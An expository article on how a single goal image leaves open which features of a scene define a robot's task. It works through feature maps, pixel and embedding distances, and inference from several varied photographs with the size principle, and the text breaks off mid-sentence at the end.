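# Ambiguity of goal images about which features define the task

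## What a goal image fixes and what it leaves open

A goal image is a picture of a finished task that a person gives to a robot as its objective. For example, someone might photograph a room when it is tidy, and the robot's job from then on is to return the room to that state. *Flow as Flow* (2026), a paper on robot arms that work from goal images, uses room tidying as its practical example. The picture usually comes from a camera, but a simulator or an image generator can also produce one.

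A photograph of a tidy room also shows the weather outside the window, which lamps were on, and where a visitor had left a cup. The person who took it cares about some of these details and not others, but nothing in the image shows which. Researchers have tried many ways to supply that information.

Suppose a user wants a robot to put a fork 10 cm to the right of a plate, wherever the plate is. Forks usually go on the left, so the robot can't rely on convention. To show the goal, the user sets one place and photographs it. In the photograph, the plate is near the left end of the table, the fork is 10 cm to its right, the tablecloth is blue, the lamp is on, and a cup stands at the far edge. The next evening, the user gives the robot the photograph and a fork. The plate is now at the right end of the table, the tablecloth is gone, the lamp is off, and the cup is in the middle and full of tea.

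### How a robot uses the picture

A *goal-conditioned policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on the current observation and a goal. It is written $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ and goal $g$. The same rule produces different behaviour when the goal changes. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trains such a policy on about 60,000 hours of human and robot recordings. In one demonstration, a robot faces a bottle and some coloured blocks. Given one goal image, it puts the bottle in front of the green block, and given another, with the network unchanged, it puts the bottle on top of the large purple block.

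A *planner* instead uses a world model, a learned model that predicts how the scene will change under the robot's actions. The planner runs many candidate action sequences through the world model, picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal image, carries out its first action, then observes the scene again and replans. The planner's choice of actions therefore depends heavily on how closeness is measured.

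Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, compare goal images with older ways of specifying a task. Writing a reward function, a formula that scores each state, takes expertise and can leave loopholes, and demonstrating the whole task takes effort. A picture can also specify a layout more exactly than a sentence can, and *Open-HumanWAM* adopts goal images because instructions often leave the arrangement of objects open. But Cui and colleagues point out that someone usually has to do the task first in order to photograph the result, which makes the robot less useful. *EpicWorldModel* (2026), a paper on planning with world models, lists goal images among its own limitations because language is the more natural way to state many real tasks.

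The biggest attraction of goal images is in training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to generate goals with almost no extra work. In its toy problem, each action flips one bit in a string of $n$ bits, and the agent gets a penalty at every step until the string matches a target. With a long string, a learner almost never reaches the target by chance, so it has no successes to learn from. But every failed attempt would have succeeded if its final string had been the target. The training program therefore stores each attempt a second time, with the final string as the goal. A standard learning algorithm solved strings of up to 50 bits with this relabelling, compared with 13 bits without it.

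For robots with cameras, this trick makes the last frame of any recording a goal image for everything before it, and nobody has to label anything. Current systems choose goal images in different ways. *Open-HumanWAM* uses the last frame of the recording for 20% of training examples, a frame from two to eight seconds ahead for 40%, and the last frame of an upcoming subtask for another 20%. The remaining 20% have no goal image.

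Relabelling takes the goal image and the observation from the same recording, so the lamp and the tablecloth nearly always match. As a side effect, relabelled recordings contain very few cases in which the cloth in the goal image differs from the cloth on the table, and the policy can learn very little from them about what to do when it does.

### The goal set and the feature map

The *goal set* is all the states the user would accept, and a goal image shows one of them. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses such a set to define a standard robotics task, bringing a physical environment into a specified state. The specified state can be any member of a set of acceptable states, and a list of yes-or-no tests is a convenient way to describe that set.

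A *feature* is any property of a state that can take a value, such as the distance between fork and plate or the brightness of the room. A *feature map* $\phi$ takes a state and returns the values of the features that matter, and only those. A state $s$ counts as success when

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s_{\text{goal}}),$$

where $s_{\text{goal}}$ is the state in the goal image. For the fork, $\phi$ returns the position of the fork minus the position of the plate. It returns nothing about the cloth, the lamp, the cup or the plate's own place on the table.

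Andrychowicz and colleagues needed a map from states to goals because relabelling an attempt requires identifying the goal it achieved. In their simulated pushing task, the full state includes the angle and velocity of every robot joint and the position, rotation and velocity of every object. Their map keeps only the position of the box, and an attempt succeeds if the box ends within a fixed tolerance of the target. They could write this in one line because they had set the task themselves and could read the coordinates from the simulator.

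*ACTRCE* (2019) considers an agent that must walk up to a particular object in a 3-D world, and remarks that no subset of the raw pixels can represent that goal in the abstract. The same is true of the fork and the plate. If the plate is at the other end of the table, a correct arrangement occupies entirely different pixels from the ones in the photograph. So the user could not supply $\phi$ by crossing out the irrelevant parts of the photograph, because what remained would still fix the fork and the plate in their original positions.

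A single photograph does not determine $\phi$. Suppose the state of a table consists of $n = 5$ binary features: whether the fork is 10 cm to the right of the plate, the plate is at the left end, the cloth is on, the lamp is on, and the cup is at the far edge. Each feature either matters to the user or does not, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible choices of relevant features, and each gives a different goal set. If all five matter, only the photographed state satisfies the goal. If only the fork matters, the other four features are free and $2^4 = 16$ states satisfy it. If none matter, all 32 states do.

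The photograph rules out none of these 32 choices, because the photographed state matches itself on every feature. In general, one goal image is consistent with all $2^n$ choices of relevant features from $n$ features. Twenty features would still be a sparse description of a dining table, but they allow 1,048,576 choices.

The count is also low, because it covers only tasks of the form "match the picture on these features". A user might accept the cup only at the far edge when the lamp is on, but anywhere when the lamp is off. If the goal set can be any collection of states that includes the photographed one, then each of the other 31 states is independently in or out, and five features allow $2^{31}$ goal sets, about two billion.

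### Over-specification

A goal image *over-specifies* a task when it fixes nuisance features, which are details in the picture that do not affect success. *RT-Trajectory* (2023), which compares several ways of telling a robot what to do, uses the term this way for goal images and gives background pixels as its example. *RoboCat* (2023), which trains one policy for many manipulation tasks, mentions two more such features, lighting and the positions of distractors (objects irrelevant to the task).

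The photographed state belongs to all 32 goal sets, so a robot that reproduced it exactly would satisfy the user whichever features were relevant. The ambiguity can therefore matter only when exact reproduction is impossible or takes extra effort.

The robot cannot match the photograph exactly, because the cloth in it is now in the wash. It therefore has to trade one mismatch against another, and it cannot do that sensibly without some view of which mismatches matter. A fork lying where it was in the photograph, but a metre from the plate, may well look more like the photograph than a fork correctly placed beside the plate. Copying the photograph literally would also make the robot move things it should leave alone, dragging the plate back to the left end of the table and carrying a full cup of tea to the far edge.

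Batra and colleagues would count that as a failure. They propose a "do no harm" test alongside the tests for the task itself, under which a robot that disturbs unrelated objects scores zero, however well it placed the relevant ones. A robot that perfectly reproduces an old photograph can therefore score zero, because success now depends partly on where the cup stood when the robot began, which the photograph doesn't show.

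Trained policies respond to some parts of a goal image more than others. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) fed pictures from several image generators to two existing policies on a simulated benchmark, and scored the pictures on 15 qualities. Whether a picture showed the right object in the right final state had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the policies' success, while photorealism had a correlation of about zero. So these policies had learned to respond to roughly the object that moved. That default is useful when the task is to move a fork, but it comes from the training data and wouldn't help a user who also wanted the lamp on. Chatterjee and colleagues also warn that spurious changes in a picture, such as an object the generator added, can still mislead a policy.

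People who need an arrangement to come out right tend to specify the feature map $\phi$ by hand. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no dedicated robot training, arrange objects to match a single overhead photograph. It succeeded in all three trials with blocks that had to form a T and all three with fruit. The prompt for the blocks told it to match the picture in "color, relative position, and spacing", and the prompt for the fruit replaced colour with fruit identity. The experimenters thus wrote the feature map in English, and the photograph supplied the values. They compared runs with and without the photograph, so we don't know whether the model would have chosen the same features without being told. It might have for blocks and fruit, but it is harder to say for a fork on the wrong side of a plate.

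### Under-specification

The opposite failure is that the image hides a relevant feature, or has no way of expressing it, so that different tasks share one picture. The clearest case comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FoAM*. A robot has to put a bitter melon into a closed locker with several shelves, on the bottom shelf in one task and on the middle shelf in the other. The melon is visible in the first image and gone from the last. Both tasks end in the same picture of a closed locker, and no amount of staring at it will reveal the shelf. (Their remedy is to give the robot an instruction together with the image.)

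The definition of success fails when features are hidden, because the equation above assumes that the robot can read $\phi(s_{\text{goal}})$ from the image. In the locker example, even if the user told the robot that only the shelf matters, the robot still could not determine which shelf. Over-specification is the opposite problem, where the robot can see the value of every feature on the table but cannot determine which ones matter.

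Batra and colleagues had described the general problem six years earlier: if some objects are out of view in the goal image, many placements are compatible with it. They add that a picture may be a poor way to ask for one object to go inside another. Goal images can sometimes specify such a placement, however. In *Open-HumanWAM*, the same policy put a roll of tape and a tape measure into either the upper or the middle drawer of a cabinet, depending on which of two goal images it was given, presumably because the images showed enough of the drawers to tell them apart.

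An object can also leave the frame. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated scenes, "pick the right yellow block" and "transfer the right yellow block" have the same start and end images because the block is out of view at the end of both.

Even a photograph with everything in plain sight can't show how precisely an object must be placed, or whether its position is defined relative to another object. A picture of a book on a table shows one spot, but the user may be content with any spot on the table. Batra and colleagues use this case to argue that each object needs its own tolerance, since a flower has to go into a narrow vase. The photograph of the fork likewise leaves open whether 9 cm would do. Batra and colleagues would score a cup by its position relative to the saucer, but a camera records only where each object is, so "on the saucer" and "at this point of the table" look identical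 until somebody moves the saucer. Similarly, the fork photograph shows the plate's position, which misleads the robot if it treats that position as part of the goal, and doesn't show the rule that ties the fork to the plate.

### What better pictures can settle

Better photography can solve the locker problem. A picture taken with the door open, or by a second camera inside, would show the shelf. Batra and colleagues suggest giving the robot a sequence of images instead of one, with the camera positions chosen to show what a single view hides. Higher resolution makes small details legible, like the number on an oven dial. In each case, the robot can read the value of a feature that it could not read before.

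None of them removes any of the 32 choices on the dining table. A sharper photograph shows the weave of the tablecloth but not whether the tablecloth matters. If a second camera reveals five more binary features, such as whether the chair stands straight and which way the cup's handle points, the number of choices grows from 32 to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The photographed state satisfies all of them, for the same reason as before.

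Counterexamples do reduce the number of choices. Batra and colleagues also consider letting the robot explore the room in its goal state, and then adding rooms that are *not* in the goal state, so that it can learn which attributes are important. If the robot sees a second scene, identical to the photograph except that the fork lies 3 cm from the plate, and is told that the user rejects it, it can rule out the 16 of the 32 choices in which the fork's position is irrelevant. A rejected scene that differs from the photograph in all five features rules out only the choice in which no feature matters.

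## How measures of distance to a goal image weight its features

A robot with one goal image and no counterexamples is usually given a distance, a formula that compares the current scene with the goal image and returns a number, with zero for a perfect match. The robot then acts to make this number small. Some mismatches raise the number more than others, so the formula determines how much each feature counts, even though nobody has told the robot which features matter.

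For small mismatches, and ignoring interactions between features, a squared distance behaves like a weighted sum,

$$d(s, g)^2 \approx \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i^2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between scene and goal image on feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. A weight of zero makes the feature a nuisance feature. The user with the fork and the plate wants a positive weight on the gap between them and zero on everything else. No general-purpose distance has those weights.

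### Pixels

The simplest distance subtracts the two images pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose the images have 10,000 pixels each, and misplacing a fork changes 300 of them by 100 grey levels each. The squared error is $300 \times 100^2 = 3{,}000{,}000$. If the fork is in the right place but a stronger bulb makes every pixel 20 levels brighter, the error is $10{,}000 \times 20^2 = 4{,}000{,}000$. The correct arrangement in brighter light is therefore farther from the goal than the wrong arrangement in the original light. This happens because pixel distance weights a feature by the area it covers and the contrast it produces, and the fork covers little of the image.

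Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones makes this imbalance worse. The fork then adds 30,000 to the distance and the light adds 200,000, so the light counts almost seven times as much as the fork, rather than a third more.

How much harm the brighter light does depends on how the robot uses the error. If the room stays bright whatever the robot does, the light adds a similar amount to the error of every arrangement the robot can reach. Suppose half of the fork's 300 pixels turn lighter and half turn darker. In bright light, the misplaced fork then has an error of 7,000,000 and the correct arrangement has 4,000,000, so a planner chooses correctly. The light causes problems if the robot can reach a dimmer, because turning it down reduces the error more than moving the fork does. It also causes problems if a threshold decides when the task is finished. A threshold of 3,500,000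 accepts the misplaced fork in the old light and rejects the correct arrangement in the new light.

The plate's position is a worse problem than the lighting. If the robot leaves the plate at the right end of the table, a fork placed where it appears in the goal image matches that image's pixels, while a fork 10 cm from the plate adds about 3,000,000 to the error. A planner that minimises pixel distance will therefore put the fork in the wrong place, even if the lighting matches the goal image exactly.

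Pixel distance also gives little indication of progress toward the goal. When the fork doesn't overlap its outline in the photograph, the error is about the same whether the fork is 5 cm or 50 cm away. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), a paper on robots that practise reaching goal images, rejects pixel distance for the related reason that similar arrangements of the world can produce very different images.

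### Autoencoders

The 2018 paper measures distance in an embedding instead, the list of numbers into which a neural network turns an image. Its network is an autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a short list $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) summarises the procedure. The robot explores and records images, the autoencoder trains on them, and a policy then trains with the reward

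$$R(s, s_g) = -\lVert z - z_g \rVert_2,$$

where $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image.

An adaptation of the method in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) encodes each image as a list of only eight numbers and scores the rebuilt image by its mean squared pixel error. Pixel weights therefore still matter, because they influence what the encoder stores. If light and fork position vary in the recordings as much as in the example above, and the encoder has room for only one of them, storing the light reduces the error more. If the lamp was on in every recording, storing its state doesn't reduce the error, and the encoder's response to a dark room is unpredictable.

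An encoded feature may affect the distance more than its area in the image suggests, because this type of autoencoder pushes the numbers in its encoding towards a common spread.

One version of the 2018 reward weights the dimensions of the embedding explicitly. It replaces the ordinary distance with $(z - z_g)^\top A\,(z - z_g)$, where the matrix $A$ holds the weights and is derived from the encoder's uncertainty about each dimension. Equal weights worked better in practice. Neither weighting uses any information about the user. A person could in principle set $A$ by hand, but the dimensions of an embedding aren't labeled, and there may not be one for the gap between the fork and the plate.

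### Planning in a pretrained embedding

Many newer systems use an encoder already trained on a huge collection of images or video. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then uses it as the basis for a robot planner, V-JEPA 2-AC. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC both keep the encoder fixed and train a predictor that outputs the next scene's embedding, given the current scene's embedding and an action. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor needed less than 62 hours of robot video.

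Given a goal image, the two systems plan in nearly the same way:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into $z_0$ and the goal image into $z_g$.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences.
3. For each sequence, the predictor runs forward one action at a time and produces a final embedding $\hat z_T$.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance from $\hat z_T$ to $z_g$. DINO-WM adds up squared differences, $\lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$, and V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences, $\lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert_1$.
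5. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
6. The robot carries out the start of the resulting plan (one action, in V-JEPA 2-AC) and replans.

The distance in step 4 is the only objective in this loop, so the weights in the embedding determine what the robot tries to achieve. No step checks whether the fork is beside the plate.

Those weights come from the encoder's training. DINOv2 is trained to give matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies of one picture, which should lower the weight of lighting and colour. V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. Assran and colleagues argue that this lets it leave out unpredictable detail, like the exact position of each leaf on a tree. But detail that is irrelevant to the task can still be predictable. The colour and lighting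 of a hidden piece of tablecloth are easy to predict from the cloth around it, so there is no reason to expect this training to remove either.

Area still matters with these embeddings, because both encoders divide the image into a grid of patches and produce an embedding for each one. V-JEPA 2-AC uses a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per patch, and its distance adds up all 360,448 differences. A fork that covers 3% of the picture falls on about 8 of the 256 patches, while a tablecloth might cover 128. Roughly speaking, removing the cloth then adds more to the distance than misplacing the fork, unless it changes each patch less than a sixteenth as much. Because the comparison goes patch by patch, a plate at the opposite end of the table from where the goal image shows it still counts as a mismatch, as it does with pixels.

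Removing the grid can lower success rates on some tasks. Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with encoders that summarise the whole image in a single vector. In a simple maze, the success rate was at least 94% with every encoder. In Push-T, a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given pose, it was 90% with patches and 44% with the best single vector. They suggest that the single vector loses spatial detail. Such an embedding might be enough for a user who wants a generally tidy table, but it could easily lose the 10 cm.

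Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In three reaching tasks, it moved the gripper to within 4 cm of the goal position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A goal-conditioned policy trained with hindsight relabelling succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

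For those pick-and-place tasks, however, the planner needed three goal images: one with the object in the gripper, one with it near its destination, and one with it in place. It switched between them on a fixed schedule. Using the final image alone would have required planning much further ahead, which Assran and colleagues list as an unsolved difficulty. In the fork example, an arm reaching across the table makes the scene look less like a photograph of a laid place, so reaching for the fork can raise the distance when a planner looks only one action ahead, as theirs did in its timed comparison.

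### When the scene looks unfamiliar

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, May 2026) presents a software platform for testing planners of this kind, including tests on Push-T with altered appearance. It compares DINO-WM with LeWM and PLDM, which train their own encoders. All three models were trained on expert recordings. When the starts and goals also came from expert recordings, LeWM succeeded 94% of the time, PLDM 78% and DINO-WM 92%. In the appearance tests, the starts and goals came from recordings of random actions, and success fell steeply even with the appearance unchanged. The first row of this table is therefore the right baseline for the others.

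| Change to the scene | LeWM (%) | PLDM (%) | DINO-WM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Pusher colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Pusher size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Pusher shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Changes to the background colour lowered the success of LeWM and PLDM the most, though the background has no bearing on where the block should go. LeWM kept working on backgrounds close to the usual white and on green ones, which share the target marker's colour, but its success collapsed on strong reds, blues and purples. When Maes and colleagues covered parts of the picture with distractor squares, the models tolerated a few, but success dropped quickly as more were added. DINO-WM looks steadier under changes of colour, but its success rate was only 20%, so it had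 little room to fall.

These tests don't clearly show what happens when a goal image looks unlike the scene. The start and goal frames came from the same recording, 25 steps apart, and the platform keeps a changed colour fixed for a whole episode, so a robot on a red background presumably had a goal image with a red background too. With pixel distance, a colour change that appears in both images would do no harm. The learned models still failed, probably because the encoder or the predictor behaves badly on images unlike its training data, a problem that the weighted sum doesn't account for. A user who retakes the goal photograph to match the current lighting could still have this problem.

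In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (November 2026), Srivastava, Sathish and Rao separate the visual features more carefully. Each agent trains in one simulated house from the ProcTHOR collection, where it has to navigate to one object, such as a bed or a fridge, in a fixed place. The researchers then change one visual factor, check in the simulator that the floor space and starting positions are unchanged, and retest the agent without further training.

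The experiments used five houses, five training runs per house and eight types of agent. Two types learn vision from scratch with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and one of these trains on randomly recoloured images. Three use PPO with fixed pretrained encoders. The other three learn world models: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, and a version of TD-MPC2 that receives DINOv2 features. The table gives success rates for all eight together and for two of them.

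| Change to the house | Mean of eight types | PPO, vision from scratch | TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Added clutter | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Lighting | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Sky | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Look of other objects | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Look of goal object | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

The goals in this study are named objects rather than images, so it measures how much behaviour depends on appearance, not how well any distance matches a scene to a goal image. It is still relevant to how these distances weight features, because planners measure distance between embeddings from the same pretrained encoders.

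Repainting the surfaces had by far the largest effect, lowering average success from 0.94 to 0.66. Success fell from 0.90 to 0.32 in one house but only from 0.96 to 0.87 in another, and each house had only one repaint. An agent trained in only one house can use the wallpaper to work out where it is, so some of the loss may come from losing that cue rather than from a mistake about which features are relevant. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the loss of this cue from plain sensitivity to colour.

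The goal object shows how far a trained network can depart from pixel weights. Replacing the bed with a different bed shifted the distribution of colours in the image by about one grey level, and new lighting shifted it by about five. Pixel distance would make the lighting the bigger change. The PPO agent hardly reacted to the lighting, but fell from 0.94 to 0.58 when only the goal object looked different. It had apparently learned to find one particular bed. (The replacement also had a slightly different shape, though the other agents mostly coped with that.)

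Two of the pretrained encoders, MAE and I-JEPA, can be compared fairly cleanly because they share an architecture but differ in training objective. MAE was trained to rebuild the hidden pixels of an image, and I-JEPA to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. Under new lighting, success with MAE fell from 0.92 to 0.84, while with I-JEPA it stayed at about 0.90, as one would expect if rebuilding pixels forces an encoder to represent brightness. With a new goal object, success was higher with MAE, at 0.87 against 0.82 for I-JEPA. Both gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are suggestive but not conclusive.

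DINOv2 did better than either, but even the best agent's score fell ten points when colors changed. Training methods such as bisimulation try to remove this kind of dependence by keeping only information relevant to reward and control.

### Counting steps

A fork that has just slipped off the edge of the table can be a few pixels from its place in an overhead photograph and a long way from it in practice. Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, object on these grounds to ordinary distances between states and to distances in autoencoder embeddings, because neither takes account of how the world moves. They measure distance in actions. Let $m(s_j \mid s_i)$ be the average number of steps a policy takes to reach state $s_j$ for the first time from $s_i$. The distance is the average of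 the trip out and the trip back:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(s_j \mid s_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(s_i \mid s_j).$$

A distance that estimates the number of steps between two states can be learned without labels. The training program picks two states from one recording, counts the steps between them, and adjusts an embedding function until the distance between the two states' embeddings approximates that count.

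A step-count distance weights each feature by the number of actions needed to change it. If pressing the lamp switch takes one action and moving the fork takes forty, the fork counts far more, which is an improvement on pixel distance. But moving the cup to the far edge of the table, where the goal image shows it, might also take forty actions. The cup then counts as much as the fork, and the robot will carry it across the table. The number of actions depends on the robot and the room, and has no particular connection to what the user wants.

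Some features have no step count in the recordings. The tablecloth, for example, is in the wash, and if no recording shows the table both with and without it, there are no steps to count between those two states. The network still returns a number for them, but only by extrapolating.

The step count also depends on which policy takes the steps. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues reward the agent when its distance to the goal falls below a threshold $\epsilon$, so all states within $\epsilon$ of the goal serve as goal states. As training changes the policy, the step counts change too, and the same $\epsilon$ includes different states. One remedy they propose is to measure distance with a random policy, which stays fixed during training.

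### Setting the weights with training pairs

It is also possible to choose the weights deliberately. Maeda, Väätäinen and Yoshida (2020), in *Visual Task Progress Estimation with Appearance Invariant Embeddings*, wanted a distance that would respond to how far a task had progressed and to nothing else, so that two tidy desks would be close together however different they looked. They trained a network $f$ on triplets of images: an anchor $x^a$, a second image $x^p$ from the same stage of the task but with a different appearance, and a third image $x^n$ from another stage. Training minimises

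$$\lVert f(x^a) - f(x^p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x^a) - f(x^n)\rVert^2 + \alpha,$$

which pulls the first two together and pushes the third away. The margin $\alpha$, which they set to 0.2, says how much farther away the third should be.

Maeda and colleagues simulated two tasks, clearing objects off a floor and pouring into a cup. They generated 200 runs of each with random colours, viewpoints, shapes and sizes, and filmed every run with four cameras. Training reduces the weight of features that vary between $x^a$ and $x^p$ and increases the weight of features that separate $x^n$ from both, so they specified the relevant features by choosing the pairs. Their choice suits these tasks, but a network that has learned to ignore the shape and colour of objects on a floor would be useless to someone who wanted only the red ones removed.

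In the fork example, the matching pairs would be photographs of correctly laid places that differ in cloth, lighting and plate position, so a single photograph can't provide them.

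## Inferring the relevant features from several varied goal images

A user can make such a set of photographs by setting the place correctly on several evenings, with the plate in a different position each time, and photographing the result. If two of the photographs differ in some feature, the user accepts both values of it and so can't be requiring a particular one.

In a second photograph of the table with five binary features, the fork is still 10 cm to the right of the plate, the lamp is on and the cup is at the far edge, but the plate is now at the right end and the cloth is gone. Since both photographs show correctly laid tables, neither the plate's place nor the cloth can be relevant. This removes 24 of the 32 possible choices of relevant features and leaves 8. A third photograph, with the lamp off and the cup in the middle, leaves only two choices, in which either the fork's position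 alone matters or nothing does. More photographs of correctly laid tables can't rule out either of these, because a user who accepts every table would accept all of them too.

This reasoning fails for a user who cares about the cup's position only when the lamp is on. Both the lamp and the cup's position matter to that user, but both vary across the tables the user accepts. The reasoning also depends on which features the robot considers. The positions of the fork and the plate both change from photograph to photograph, so a robot that checks them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. It has to treat the gap between them as a separate feature.

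Relations between objects can be ambiguous in the same way. *K-VIL* (2022), a method that learns geometric constraints from visual demonstrations, needs some variation in an object to identify which part of it matters. When every demonstration of hanging a hat used the same rack, the method could not choose among 300 candidate reference points on the rack. With two versions of the rack, the hat kept a fixed position only relative to points near where it touched the rack.

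### Features that stay constant by chance

Some nuisance features will happen to have the same value in every photograph. Suppose there are $m$ of them, all binary, and each takes either value with equal probability, independently of the others and of the earlier photographs. A given feature has the same value in all $K$ photographs with probability $2 \times (1/2)^K$, so the expected number that never change is

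$$\frac{m}{2^{K-1}}.$$

With 20 nuisance features, the expected number that stay the same across all the photographs by chance is 1.25 for five photographs and 0.04 for ten. About 72% of sets of five would have at least one such feature, compared with about 4% of sets of ten. Under these assumptions, a few extra photographs nearly solve the problem.

Real features vary less evenly, so they are harder to rule out. If the lamp is on during 90% of evenings, there is about a 35% chance that it is on in all ten photographs. Out of twenty such features, about seven would be constant across the ten photographs.

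Most people would also take several photographs in one session, so the photographs would not be independent. A user who moves the plate and the cup between shots, but leaves the cloth and the lamp alone, has many observations of the plate and only one of the cloth. For features that stay fixed all evening, $K$ should be the number of evenings. If 10 of the 20 nuisance features stay fixed all evening, ten photographs from two evenings leave about five of those 10 constant across all the photographs.

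Continuous features make things harder, because a robot that looks for relations like the gap between fork and plate has to consider combinations of features. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, look for such combinations in successful demonstrations of manipulation tasks. The position and orientation of one object relative to another has six dimensions, three for translation and three for rotation. Their method measures how much the demonstrations vary along each direction in this six-dimensional space, and treats a direction as constrained if its standard deviation is below 4 mm. (It converts rotations into the distance that points on the object move.)

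The method measures variation around the average demonstration, so $K$ demonstrations can vary in at most $K-1$ directions. With five demonstrations, at least two of the six directions show no variation, whatever the task. Genua and colleagues compared the number of constrained directions their method found with the number implied by each task's set-up. The two numbers matched in 82.4% of checks with 5 demonstrations, 92.6% with 10, 94.3% with 30 and 96.0% with 70.

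By the same limit, five photographs of a table with 20 continuous features leave at least 16 directions without any variation. The binary count gave 1.25 constant features for five photographs because it considered features only one at a time. If any weighted combination of features can be relevant, the robot can discover the gap, but it must also rule out many more coincidences.

With enough demonstrations, the method learned which features to ignore. Tilting a carried can by 45 degrees lowered the method's score for execution quality from 0.99 to 0.65, while tilting a sphere, whose orientation is irrelevant, lowered it only from 0.99 to 0.92. But the demonstrations came from a simulator that randomised the objects' starting positions and orientations. Someone taking photographs at home would have to vary these deliberately.

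Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, give a general version of the requirement. They train an encoder on pairs of observations that share the relevant content, and they want one part of the embedding to hold that content and nothing else. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the nuisance features between the two members of a pair. Their proof requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top \Delta)^2\big] > 0 \quad \text{for every direction } v \neq 0,$$

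so every combination of nuisance features has to change in at least some pairs. One pair doesn't have to change everything. Some can change the lamp and others the camera. But if viewpoint and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and the encoder can't distinguish it from relevant content.

Small changes give weak evidence. If $\varepsilon$ is the remaining average squared disagreement between paired embeddings, and $\mu$ is the smallest average squared change in any direction, then up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}$ of nuisance information can leak into the part that should be invariant. A feature that changes by a tenth as much allows up to ten times the leakage.

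Training on incorrect pairs can be worse than using no pairs. In a synthetic test, Hua and colleagues recovered the shared factors with an $R^2$ of 0.998 from correct pairs, 0.961 without pairs, and 0.713 from shuffled pairs. Mixing goal photographs from two tasks in one folder could similarly hurt inference, since the features that matter in one task would vary across the folder.

### The size principle

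The three photographs of the dining table left two possibilities: the user cares only about the fork's position, or the user accepts any arrangement. Most people would infer that the fork's position matters, because a user who accepts any arrangement would be unlikely to produce three photographs in a row with the fork 10 cm to the right of the plate.

The psychologist Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, turns this intuition into a calculation. Assume that the examples are independent random draws from the true goal set, which makes the robot a *literal learner*. (A teacher who picks examples on purpose calls for a different calculation.) If $h$ is a candidate goal set with $|h|$ states, the probability of seeing $K$ particular examples is

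$$p(x_1, \dots, x_K \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^K}$$

when all of them belong to $h$, and zero otherwise. Smaller sets that contain all the examples therefore get more support, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. This is the *size principle*. Sixteen states satisfy the user if only the fork matters, and 32 do if nothing matters, so three photographs favour the fork by $(32/16)^3 = 8$ to 1.

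Tenenbaum tested the idea on eight people with a game about whole numbers up to 100. They saw one or more examples of an unknown concept and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it. Given only 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, with slightly higher ratings for numbers like 8 and 17. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, though all four examples are also even numbers. There are 50 even numbers in the range but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the size principle favours the powers by about 8 to 1 after one example and by about 4,800 to 1 after four.

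The full model weights every candidate concept by its probability, and its predictions matched people's ratings with an $R^2$ of 0.91. A version that left out the sizes of the concepts had an $R^2$ of 0.74. A version that always used the smallest concept consistent with the examples had an $R^2$ of 0.47, largely because it was too conservative when the examples didn't clearly favor one rule. For example, it predicted that 16 was the only member of the concept when 16 was the only example.

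A robot with one goal image has the same problem. If all five features of the table matter, the goal set contains one state and the photograph has a likelihood of 1. If only the fork matters, the likelihood is 1/16. If all 32 choices start out equally probable (a flat prior), one photograph makes "everything matters" 16 times as probable as "only the fork matters", and more probable than any other choice. With only one image, the size principle therefore favors copying it literally.

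So either variation or the prior has to do the work. If features are relevant independently of each other, with prior probability $\pi$, then a binary feature that has kept the same value through $K$ photographs has odds of

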